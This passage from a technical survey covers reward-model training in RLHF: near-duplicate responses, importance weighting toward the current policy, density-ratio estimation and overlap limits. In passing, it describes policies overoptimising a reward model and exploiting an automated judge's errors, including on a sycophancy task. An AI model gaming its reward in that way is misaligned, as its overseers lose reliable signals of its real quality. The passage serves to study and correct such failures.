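Grouping has the weakness that its boundaries are sharp. If a classifier puts one refund phrasing in a separate group because it mentions a deadline, there are three equally weighted groups instead of two, and the refund's total rises from 50% to 67%. Grouping can also put responses that disagree in the same group if they are linked by a chain of responses that each closely match the next. A developer can test for these problems by changing the cut-off for grouping and checking whether the reward model's ranking changes.

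### Duplicates in larger comparison sets

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when annotators choose the best of several responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at 50%. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets instead predicts that each of the three answers will get a third, because it assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between two others. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

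Fitting a softmax choice model to real choices can reverse the ranking of two kinds of answer when one kind has near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind and 40% prefer the other, and annotators see two versions of the popular kind and one of the other. If the 60% split evenly between the two versions, each version gets 30% of the choices and the less popular answer gets 40%, so the model scores the less popular answer 0.29 higher than either version. With one answer of each kind, the popular one would score 0.41 higher.

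Xu and colleagues derive a threshold for this reversal when a policy samples the options and the reward model gives all answers of one kind the same score. The kind that most people prefer scores lower if the percentage of people who prefer it is below its average share of the options in sets that contain both kinds. In pairs, that share is always 50%, so the majority's choice scores higher. If the policy produces the preferred kind 80% of the time and annotators see four options, the share is 66%, so a kind that 60% of people prefer scores lower.

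They also tested this on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who favoured the informative answers about 70% of the time. With one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of the test pairs. With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%, although the annotators still favoured GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time.

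Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons, but warn that this may have other flaws. If the chosen response counts as beating each of the others, the problem remains. In 100 choices, annotators pick GPT-3.5's answer 30 times, and it beats three GPT-4 answers each time, for 90 wins. They pick a GPT-4 answer 70 times, but it beats only one GPT-3.5 answer each time, for 70 wins. Complete rankings solve the problem in this example, because annotators who prefer informative answers would rank all three GPT-4 answers above the short one. Grouping the three GPT-4 answers before counting the choices also works.

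Near-duplicates in these sets hurt similar responses by splitting votes with them. In pairwise data, they instead change what other responses are compared against, so copies of food descriptions help descriptions of art. A developer therefore can't correct both problems by adjusting the same weights in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues found a further problem with methods that use a policy's log probability directly as the reward, which arises even when responses are compared in pairs. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and 60% of people prefer any answer of the first kind to any of the second. The fitted policy then makes each wording of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. If the first kind has 10 wordings and the second has 100, the policy produces the preferred kind only 13% of the time. Long answers usually have more equivalent wordings than short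 ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

### Whether frequency should count

All these corrections treat the number of phrasings as an accident, which is easiest to justify when the number comes from the sampling process. If one engineer generates twice as many food descriptions as another, people's opinion of art doesn't change, so the reward model's ranking shouldn't either. Procaccia and colleagues add that a robust method would make datasets easier to extend and harder to manipulate.

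However, a response's frequency can also indicate how often users will receive it. If the policy will give the refund answer 90% of the time, errors in scoring refund answers will affect most users. A reward model that can't fit every response well should therefore be most accurate on refund answers.

In the length example, suppose the pairs the reward model will score in use follow the 75/25 mix of short and long pairs. Fitting that mix leaves an average divergence from the true preferences of 0.25. If we instead treat many of the short pairs as redundant and give both kinds equal weight, the slope falls to 0 and the average divergence on the pairs in use rises to 0.33.

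Frequency also has a natural interpretation when annotators disagree. If half of a policy's descriptions are about food, an art description beats the policy's current output more often than a romance description does. A developer who wants to improve on that output as often as possible has a reason to put art first, and wouldn't want a correction to remove the extra weight on food.

A developer can group responses by meaning and pool the labels within each group, then weight each group according to the intended use. If the developer knows how often to expect each meaning, those frequencies are a better basis for the weights than the volume of an embedding space. Equal weight per meaning suits a developer who doesn't know the frequencies or who wants rare answers to count as much as common ones.

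Frequencies from the current policy also go out of date as training changes the policy. In the three-topic calculation, the policy trained on the reward from half-food data wrote about art 85% of the time. Annotators would prefer a romance description to that policy's output about two thirds of the time, and an art description only about half the time. A developer who lets frequency affect the response weights therefore has to update them as the policy changes.

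## Reweighting comparisons toward the current policy

A developer can update the weights without buying new labels. If the developer knows how likely the old and new policies are to produce each response, importance weighting lets the old comparisons stand in for comparisons between the new policy's responses. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when this method improves a fitted model and when it makes the fit worse.

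### The importance-weighting identity

Let $C(z)$ be the frequency of pair $z$ in the data, $C'(z)$ its frequency under the target distribution, and $\ell(z)$ the expected loss on that pair. Then

$$\sum_z C'(z)\,\ell(z)=\sum_z C(z)\,w(z)\,\ell(z),\qquad w(z)=\frac{C'(z)}{C(z)}.$$

The ratio $w(z)$ is the importance weight. The identity holds if every pair that can occur under the target can also occur in the data, and if annotators would judge a given pair the same way in both settings.

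In the length example, data with 75% short pairs and 25% long ones gave a slope of +0.40. Suppose the policy's responses have since become longer, so that the reward model will now score 25% short pairs and 75% long ones. Reweighting the data to match gives short pairs a weight of $0.25/0.75=1/3$ and long pairs a weight of $0.75/0.25=3$. The longer response then wins $0.25\times0.881+0.75\times0.119=31\%$ of the weighted comparisons, and the slope becomes −0.40. With no new labels, the average divergence from the true preferences on the pairs the model will score falls from 0.56 to 0.25.

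As the data grow, the weighted loss approaches the expected loss on the target, so the weighted fit approaches the best fit available there, a property statisticians call consistency. The unweighted fit stays near +0.40 however many comparisons the developer adds. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) state more generally, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, that under misspecification the ordinary fit can be inconsistent when the weighted one is consistent.

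Even with weighting, the reward model can't represent a preference for 500 words, so the large error moves from the long pairs to the short ones. A policy trained on a slope of −0.40 will shorten its responses to below 500 words, where the reward is now wrong, and the developer will have to recalculate the weights.

### What weighting costs when the model is correct

Suppose instead that the reward model can fit $r=-a(L-5)^2$, where $a$ is unknown and its true value is 1/4. Both kinds of pair then have a reward gap of $8a$, so each label is equally informative about $a$ whichever kind of pair it comes from. The unweighted fit uses all the labels equally. The weighted fit counts each label on a long pair nine times as much as one on a short pair, and so relies mostly on a quarter of the data. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of

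$$\mathbb{E}_C[w^2]=0.75\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+0.25\times3^2=2.33.$$

The developer needs 2.33 times as many labels for the same precision and gains nothing, because the unweighted fit had no bias to remove.

Shimodaira proved that, for very large samples, the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best when it is correct. Ge and colleagues extended the result for correct models to limited data. They showed that with $n$ examples, the unweighted fit's excess loss on the target is at most a multiple of $\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information under the sampling and target distributions. They also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. This result doesn't require the density ratio to be bounded, but their guarantee for the weighted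 fit does. The corresponding quantity for the weighted fit is never smaller than the trace. In the example with unknown $a$, the trace is 1 and the weighted fit's quantity is 2.33.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, which would make weighting a poor default. That argument is doubtful for reward models, because adding parameters doesn't remove the misspecification caused by disagreement among annotators.

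A developer who isn't sure can compromise by raising each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which flattens the weights. In the length example, the compromise looks like this:

| Power $\eta$ | Weights (short, long) | Slope of the misspecified model | Labels needed if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | +0.40 | 1.00 × |
| 0.5 | 0.58, 1.73 | 0 | 1.33 × |
| 1 | 0.33, 3.00 | −0.40 | 2.33 × |

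For moderate-sized samples, Shimodaira recommends choosing the weights by an information criterion, which uses the data to estimate the expected loss on the target.

Another compromise replaces $w$ with the relative weight $w/(\alpha+(1-\alpha)w)$, which cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weights become 0.5 and 1.5, and the slope is again 0. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such corrections, points out that relative ratios gain stability by changing what is estimated. Here the developer in effect fits the reward to a 50/50 mix, which matches neither the data nor the target.

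### Why a fixed reward model falls behind its policy

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply importance weighting to the reward model. They aim to explain overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising during policy training while response quality stalls or falls.

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the compared responses and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the policy after some training. With unlimited comparisons, the standard fit approaches $r_{\text{old}}$, the best reward function in the class for pairs from the old policy. The next policy update, however, scores responses from the new policy, for which the best function is $r_{\text{new}}$. By definition,

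$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(r_{\text{old}})\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(r_{\text{new}}).$$

If the class doesn't contain the true reward, the two sides generally differ once the policy has moved. More comparisons from the old policy don't close the gap, so every later update follows a gradient from the wrong reward. Ackermann and colleagues also try to show that the gap persists by deriving an upper bound on it that doesn't vanish, but the gap could still be zero under such a bound. The length example does show a persistent gap, since its two sides differ by 0.31 even with unlimited data.

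This argument covers one cause of overoptimisation. A correctly specified reward model can also score responses wrongly if it was trained on too few comparisons between responses like those the policy now produces. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes how a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move further from its training data. Reweighting can remove the bias that arises when a misspecified model fits some comparisons at the expense of others, but it can't supply missing comparisons.

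If both responses in each pair are independent draws from the old policy, the weight for a pair is the product of two density ratios:

$$w(x,y,y')=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

The prompt's frequency and the annotator's chance of choosing $y$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the weight. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the first response and half as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The formula gives the wrong weights when the developer has dropped ties or kept only the best and worst of several samples, because the product of the old probabilities is then no longer the pair's frequency in the data. The developer also has to compute each policy's probabilities at the temperature used to sample from it.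 Ackermann and colleagues sampled the responses in their comparisons at a temperature of 1.0, but their policies generated training responses at 0.7.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that judging a reward model by the policy it produces amounts to judging its predictions under the reference distribution with exponential weights, because standard policy training weights responses exponentially by reward. In the three-topic example, the policy trained on the reward from equal shares wrote about romance 75% of the time and about food 5% of the time. If comparisons were reweighted toward that policy, one between two romance descriptions would count about five times as much as before, and one between two food descriptions only about 2% as much.

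When annotators disagree, weighting also replaces the candidate distribution with the current policy, so the reward ranks responses by their Borda score against the policy's current responses. If preferences are cyclic, this ranking may never settle. Food has the highest Borda score against a policy that writes almost only about romance. If the policy moves to food, art scores highest, and if it moves to art, romance does. Ackermann and colleagues caution that correcting the reward model doesn't guarantee that training will reach an optimal policy.

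They do prove that the weighted fit approaches the best fit on the new policy's pairs. Let $\tilde r$ be the fit to $N$ comparisons, $W$ the largest weight and $M$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\tilde r)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(r_{\text{new}})\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W M\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the class of reward models can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Setting $W=1$ gives the bound for ordinary training without a shift. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments, rewards between −2 and 2, and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about $0.02\,W$. When the largest weight is about 34, that term alone equals 0.69, the loss of a reward model that gives every response the same score. The theorem therefore establishes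 consistency but guarantees little about accuracy when some weights are large.

### Retraining in stages

In principle, the reward model needs new weights after every policy update. That would take too much compute, so Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling works in stages.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned starting model, label them, and fit a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for a fixed number of samples, with a penalty for moving away from the policy as it stood at the start of the stage.
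3. Calculate how likely the new policy is to produce each response in the original comparisons, and weight every pair accordingly.
4. Fit the reward model again with these weights, then return to step 2.

The labels and the compared responses stay the same. Most of the experiments used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a second network that predicts the expected reward. Ackermann and colleagues reset this network between stages because it was trained to predict rewards from the previous reward model. They also moved the penalty's reference point to the latest policy because the new reward model should be accurate there.

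For language models, they flattened the weights with $\eta=0.001$ and used relative weights with $\alpha=0.9$. This leaves very little of the correction. Relative weights can't exceed 10, and flattening reduces 10 to $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, so weighting can't make any pair count even 0.3% more. For a pair to count 10% less, its raw weight would have to be around $e^{-105}$. If both responses had 106 tokens, the new policy would have to give each token, on average, about 60% of its old probability. Averaging the density ratio over the tokens of a 106-token response would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, though they suggest that their setting roughly does this.

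### What the experiments support

A small experiment tested the idea with raw weights. The "responses" were points in a square, the true reward had many peaks and valleys, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Under standard training, the policy's true reward rose at first, then fell as the policy left the region where the reward model was accurate. When the reward model was refit after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

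In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators. It labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final policies. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short requests from AlpacaFarm, a chatbot dataset. One baseline, Reward Learning on Policy, retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses with synthetic labels. It samples ten responses to a prompt, groups them by meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as the winner if that group is big enough.

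The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

| | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
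| Standard reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Reward Learning on Policy | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Corrected, two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| Corrected, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The three-stage version beat standard reinforcement learning in every column. In the summarisation experiments with PPO, both methods trained on the same number of samples. The first column averages three runs, and each of the others is from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with standard training to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, compared with 549 minutes for standard training.

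It is less clear that the importance weights cause the improvement. In a single-run ablation on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the value network and the optimiser raised this to 60.0%. Moving the penalty's fixed point to the latest policy, while keeping the original reward model, raised it to 67.5%. The full two-stage method reached 68.6%, so the moved penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs of the two-stage method. None of the ablations refits the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining gain could come from refitting the model rather than from the importance weights.

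The results for different exponents are also inconclusive. Without relative weights, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. All four beat the 64.4% from standard training, but the win rates show no trend as the weights get less flat. More frequent refits, which should track the policy better, gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network is still inaccurate soon after each reset.

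Together, the experiments make a good case for training in stages but only a weak one for importance weighting in language models. They include no disagreement between annotators, one of the main reasons to expect misspecification, because the simulated annotator always chose the response it scored higher.

### Weighting by the current policy alone

Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem, because it also trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's loss by $\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)$, which is the importance weight without its denominator.

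Ackermann and colleagues derive their weights by imagining that pairs are sampled from the current policy and kept only if the dataset has a label for them. Over many draws, each labeled pair appears in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under that policy. Weighting by this product would give the right mix if the dataset contained every possible pair equally often, but a real dataset already contains more of the responses its generator tended to write. They point out that the weights are exact, up to a constant, only if the data came from a uniform policy.

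The flight example shows the size of the error. Suppose again that the policy that generated the data recommended a refund 90% of the time, so 18% of the pairs are mixed.

| Current policy recommends a refund | Mixed pairs with density-ratio weights | Mixed pairs with policy-only weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time (unchanged) | 18% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |

The density-ratio column matches what the current policy would produce in each row. In the first row, the policy hasn't changed and the data needs no correction, yet policy-only weighting removes most of the mixed pairs. This weighting multiplies each response's frequency by its probability a second time, which has the same effect as sampling the data at a temperature of 0.5.

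The probability of a whole response is tiny, so in practice Zhou and colleagues get less extreme weights by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi_{\text{new}}(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled at that point, so that the policy's own responses get weights close to 1 even where the policy is unsure. Both quantities come from the current policy, so the weights still do not depend on how the data was generated.

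Zhou and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with GPT-4-turbo's and adjusts for length. Weighting raised the average win rate over five runs from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores on MT-bench, another test of general instructions, hardly changed. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, win rates were higher than with Direct Preference Optimization in three of the six settings and lower in the other three, although they report a consistent improvement. They used the length-normalised weights without the second adjustment. Policy-only weighting therefore seems to be a heuristic that sometimes helps. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require access to the models that wrote the data.

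### Correcting the baseline instead of the comparisons

Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, use importance weights for a different purpose. Their reward model had learned quite different score levels for writing code and answering questions. They worried that a policy would carry habits from code into ordinary answers because code earned higher scores. Their Advantage Model therefore subtracts the current policy's expected reward on each prompt. The comparison data came from earlier policies $\pi'$, so a density ratio corrects the average:

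$$a(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi'(y'\mid x)}\,r(x,y')\right].$$

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two of them. Every comparison keeps its original weight. In the length example, the comparison loss would still favour a slope of +0.40. The expected reward affects the loss only through two extra terms, which penalise winners that score more than 2.5 above the average and losers that score more than 2.5 below it.

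On the HH-RLHF data, accuracy rose from 69.25% to 69.43%, while the calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual win rates, fell from 4.70 to 3.48 points. Results on a proprietary Chinese dataset were similar. The extra terms penalise extreme scores, which alone could explain why an overconfident model became better calibrated. The method helps set the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt, but the original data still determine the compromise between pairs.

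### Collecting fresh labels

An alternative to reweighting is to have annotators compare the current policy's own responses. This needs no density ratio and covers kinds of response that are missing from the old data. For example, if a length limit had removed every comparison of responses between 600 and 800 words long, a new round of labelling could fill that gap but reweighting could not. However, this approach requires new annotations and another training run each time the policy changes.

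Fresh labels can still miss rare bad responses that training will exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies how to correct an automated judge with a limited number of expert labels before training a policy against it. In the paper's simplest example, a model nearly always gives a good response but occasionally gives one of many bad ones, all of which the judge overrates. Labelling typical outputs rarely covers the bad responses, but strong optimisation against the judge will find them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad responses with a combined probability of 1%, and each label corrects only the response it belongs to. The paper's theorem implies that even 180,000 labels on the original model's outputs will leave some bad responses uncorrected with 95% probability.

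The proposed alternative is to label samples from an "envelope" distribution. The envelope gives each response the highest probability it could have under any policy that a plausible correction of the judge might lead to, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, this means sampling from a policy already optimised against the judge and giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. In the example, about 20,000 labels from the envelope are enough to correct every bad response with the same probability. A judge that generalises from one label to similar responses would need fewer labels under either scheme. In further tests on clinical notes and a sycophancy task, correcting the judge on envelope samples reduced the policy's exploitation of the judge's errors, while correcting it on the original model's outputs did not.

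The current policy's distribution is the natural target for a correction that needs to hold now, but a developer about to optimise hard should label responses the policy might produce next. *PAWS* (2026), which works on preference-based reinforcement learning more generally, instead updates the policy directly on the recorded behaviour, so that the learned scores apply to the kind of data they came from.

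### When the sampling probabilities are unknown

To compute a density ratio, a team needs the probability that each response had when it was sampled. A team that pools several datasets can still calculate this if it can run all the models that wrote the responses and knows the share $s_k$ that each model $k$ wrote. The denominator for a response is then $\sum_k s_k\,\pi_k(y\mid x)$. For closed models or undocumented sources, the team has to estimate the ratio from the responses in the dataset and a set of responses from the current policy, which requires no new labels.

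Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them works badly, because a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. Several methods therefore estimate the ratio directly. Each first represents a pair by features $z$, such as an embedding of its two responses.

- Kernel mean matching gives every pair in the dataset its own weight and chooses the weights so that the weighted average of the features equals their average in the target sample. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, lets the method match a very large set of features without listing them.
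- KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, writes the ratio as a sum of simple bumps, $w(z)=\sum_b\alpha_b\,\varphi_b(z)$ with $\alpha_b\ge0$. It makes the average of $\log w$ over the target sample as large as possible while keeping the average of $w$ over the dataset at 1. This brings the reweighted data as close as possible to the target in KL divergence.
- Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared error of the estimated ratio over the dataset. By the importance-weighting identity, this is the same as minimising $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_C[w^2]-\mathbb{E}_{C'}[w]$, and both averages can come straight from samples. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) developed an unconstrained version, uLSIF, whose coefficients come from solving one set of linear equations.

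In the length example, all three methods return weights of 1/3 and 3 if the only feature is whether a pair is short or long, the samples are large, and no penalty shrinks the estimates. They differ when there are many features and little data. KLIEP and least-squares fitting produce a function that a developer can check on held-out responses, whereas kernel mean matching gives weights only for the pairs in the dataset.

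The choice of features matters more than the choice of method, because the weights can correct only for changes that the features record. If the features record only length, the weights can't correct for a shift in tone. Coarse features do give two phrasings of the same answer the same weight, while exact string probabilities might give them very different weights. A developer who wants near-duplicates to be weighted alike can therefore compute the ratio over meanings instead of exact strings.

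*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) takes the features from the network being trained. At each training step, it weights the training data so that either the hidden-layer outputs or the losses match those on a validation sample from the target distribution, then uses these weights for the next update. The validation sample has labels, so a reward-model team would need to label a small set of new comparisons from the current policy.

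*Beyond IPS* (2026) studies online advertising, where the logs didn't record how likely the old system was to show each advertisement, so it estimates density ratios from the data. It then trains one reward model toward an equal mixture of all the candidate policies. A language-model team that wants to compare several policies with one reward model could choose its target in the same way, instead of favouring the current policy.

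Pooled datasets often differ in their labels as well as their responses. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses reward modelling as a test case for data weighting partly because preference data come from many sources and often carry noisy labels from AI judges. A density ratio doesn't account for differences in labelling. If the sources gave annotators different instructions, as the two parts of HH-RLHF did, the labelling rule varies between them even before the policy changes. The team would first have to decide which instructions match the intended use, then estimate the ratio only within the sources that followed them.

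## How much overlap a correction needs

Even when a developer knows the density ratio exactly, reweighting can leave too little data to learn from. If the current policy mostly writes responses that are rare in the old comparisons, a handful of comparisons get nearly all the weight, and the fit depends on a few annotators' choices. The damage depends on how far response frequencies in the target distribution exceed those in the data. Statisticians measure this excess by the variance of the importance weights. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, measure it by coverage coefficients, some of which are the same quantity.

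### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative as a given weighted sample. For weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the length example, 1,000 comparisons consist of 750 short pairs with weight 1/3 and 250 long pairs with weight 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,333, so the weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 429 unweighted ones.

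Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that the share $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ settles down as the data grow. In the notation used for pairs,

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\;\to\;\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_C[w^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(C'\,\|\,C)},\qquad \chi^2(C'\,\|\,C)=\sum_z\frac{\big(C'(z)-C(z)\big)^2}{C(z)}.$$

The weights average 1, so their variance equals the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, which is 1.33 in the length example. When the model was correct, weighting multiplied the number of labels needed by $1 + \chi^2 = 2.33$.

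Two other measures of the excess will come up. The maximum density ratio is the largest weight that any pair can have, and the KL divergence from the data to the target is the average of $\log w$ over the target. They always satisfy

$$e^{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;1+\chi^2\;\le\;\max w,$$

and in the length example the three values are 1.73, 2.33 and 3.

The overlap a correction needs depends on its direction. Shifting weight toward responses that are rare in the data reduces the effective sample size far more than shifting weight away from common ones. If one kind of pair makes up 1% of the data but half of the target, the effective sample size is 4% of the actual one. If it makes up half of the data but only 1% of the target, the effective sample size is 51% of the actual one.

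A correction needs more overlap when the data compares two independent responses, because the pair's weight is the product of the two responses' weights, so $1+\chi^2$ is squared. In the flight example, the policy that generated the data recommended a refund 90% of the time.

| Current policy recommends a refund | $1+\chi^2$ per response | $1+\chi^2$ per pair | What 1,000 comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
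| 90% of the time (unchanged) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.78 | 7.72 | 130 |
| 10% | 8.11 | 65.8 | 15 |

### From one choice to a whole response

In the table, a response is a single choice, but a real response contains hundreds of choices. Suppose a response has 100 words and each word is a choice between two options. The old policy takes the first option half the time and the new one takes it 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats per word (nats are the units for natural logarithms), which adds up to 8.2 nats per response. The factor $1+\chi^2$ is 1.16 per word and multiplies across words, so for the whole response it is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million.

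Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the variance usually overstates the number of samples needed, which is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, or about 3,700 here. A typical response from the new policy is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, so with far fewer samples than that, the old data probably contain no response like it.

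More precisely, let $L$ be the KL divergence of the target from the data, and suppose we want the average of some quantity $f$ over the target. With $n=e^{L+t}$ samples, the expected error is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[f^2]}\;\Big(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_{\text{target}}\big(\log w>L+t/2\big)}\Big).$$

With $n=e^{L-t}$ samples, even the average of the weights, which should be 1, will probably fall well below 1. This result requires independent samples and a target that gives zero probability to any response with zero probability under the data distribution. For $e^L$ to be a sharp threshold, $\log w$ must also vary little under the target compared with $L$. Long responses often meet this condition because their log ratio is a sum over many tokens, but a few very surprising tokens can make it fail.

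A policy that has drifted 10 nats per response therefore needs about 22,000 samples. For a pair of independent responses, the divergences add up to 20 nats, which requires about 490 million samples. The policies in Feng and colleagues' two-round experiment ended between 23 and 35 nats from their reference policy, and at 23 nats a single response needs about 10 billion samples. The 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues used correspond to 12.5 nats per pair, or a drift of about 6 nats per response.

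These figures are closer to a minimum than to a comfortable sample size. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with an exact condition. The estimate converges if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with $n$. When $\log w$ fluctuates without an upper limit, $n$ has to exceed $e^{L}$ by a factor that outgrows those fluctuations. In the 100-word example, the standard deviation of $\log w$ is 3.9 nats, nearly half of $L$. The most extreme of 3,700 responses from the old policy typically takes the first option about 68 times. More than 60% of the new policy's responses take it more often than that, so the sample doesn't cover most of the responses it is supposed to represent.

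An effective sample size calculated from the observed weights can look adequate even when overlap is poor, because the pairs that would receive the largest weights may be missing from the data. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar failure for the estimated variance, which is likely to look small by some sample size that doesn't depend on the two distributions. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total and treating anything below about 1% as safe, but they also construct a case where this check fails. One response makes up half of the target distribution and almost none of the data, and every weight equals 1/2 until that response is sampled.

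A developer who can compute exact probabilities can also check whether the raw weights average about 1. They average 0.5 in the case just described. For 100 responses in the 100-word example, they would typically average around 0.05.

The exponential requirement applies to averages of arbitrary quantities over exact strings. A fit that depends on only a few features of the responses can need much less, and one of the remedies below relies on this.

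### Why positive probability is not enough

The importance-weighting identity requires that every response the new policy can write is also possible under the old one. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that language models meet this requirement because they end with a softmax, a function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. This is correct, but it only rules out division by zero. If the old policy gives each of a response's 50 tokens a probability of one in ten, it writes that response once in $10^{50}$ attempts. No dataset will contain that response, so there will be no comparisons involving it to reweight.

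Common sampling settings break even the formal guarantee. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and rescales them. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Both give every other token a probability of zero. If the new policy chooses one of these excluded tokens 1% of the time at each step, 87% of its 200-token responses will contain at least one, and the old sampler could never have produced those responses.

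The weights for the remaining responses are also wrong if a developer computes them from the full softmax. When the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, the sampler produces each 200-token response $0.95^{-200}\approx28{,}500$ times as often as sampling from the full softmax would, and each 100-token response 169 times as often. The longer response therefore gets 169 times too much weight relative to the shorter one, so the correction introduces its own length bias. A developer who expects to reweight data later should sample without truncation or store the probabilities the sampler actually used.

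### What the learning bounds guarantee

Estimating one average is easier than choosing the best model from a large class, since the weights have to be reliable for every model in the class. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse this problem for known weights and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the wrong order. Let $R$ be a model's loss on the target, $\hat R_w$ its weighted loss on $n$ examples, and $M$ the maximum density ratio. For a single model fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

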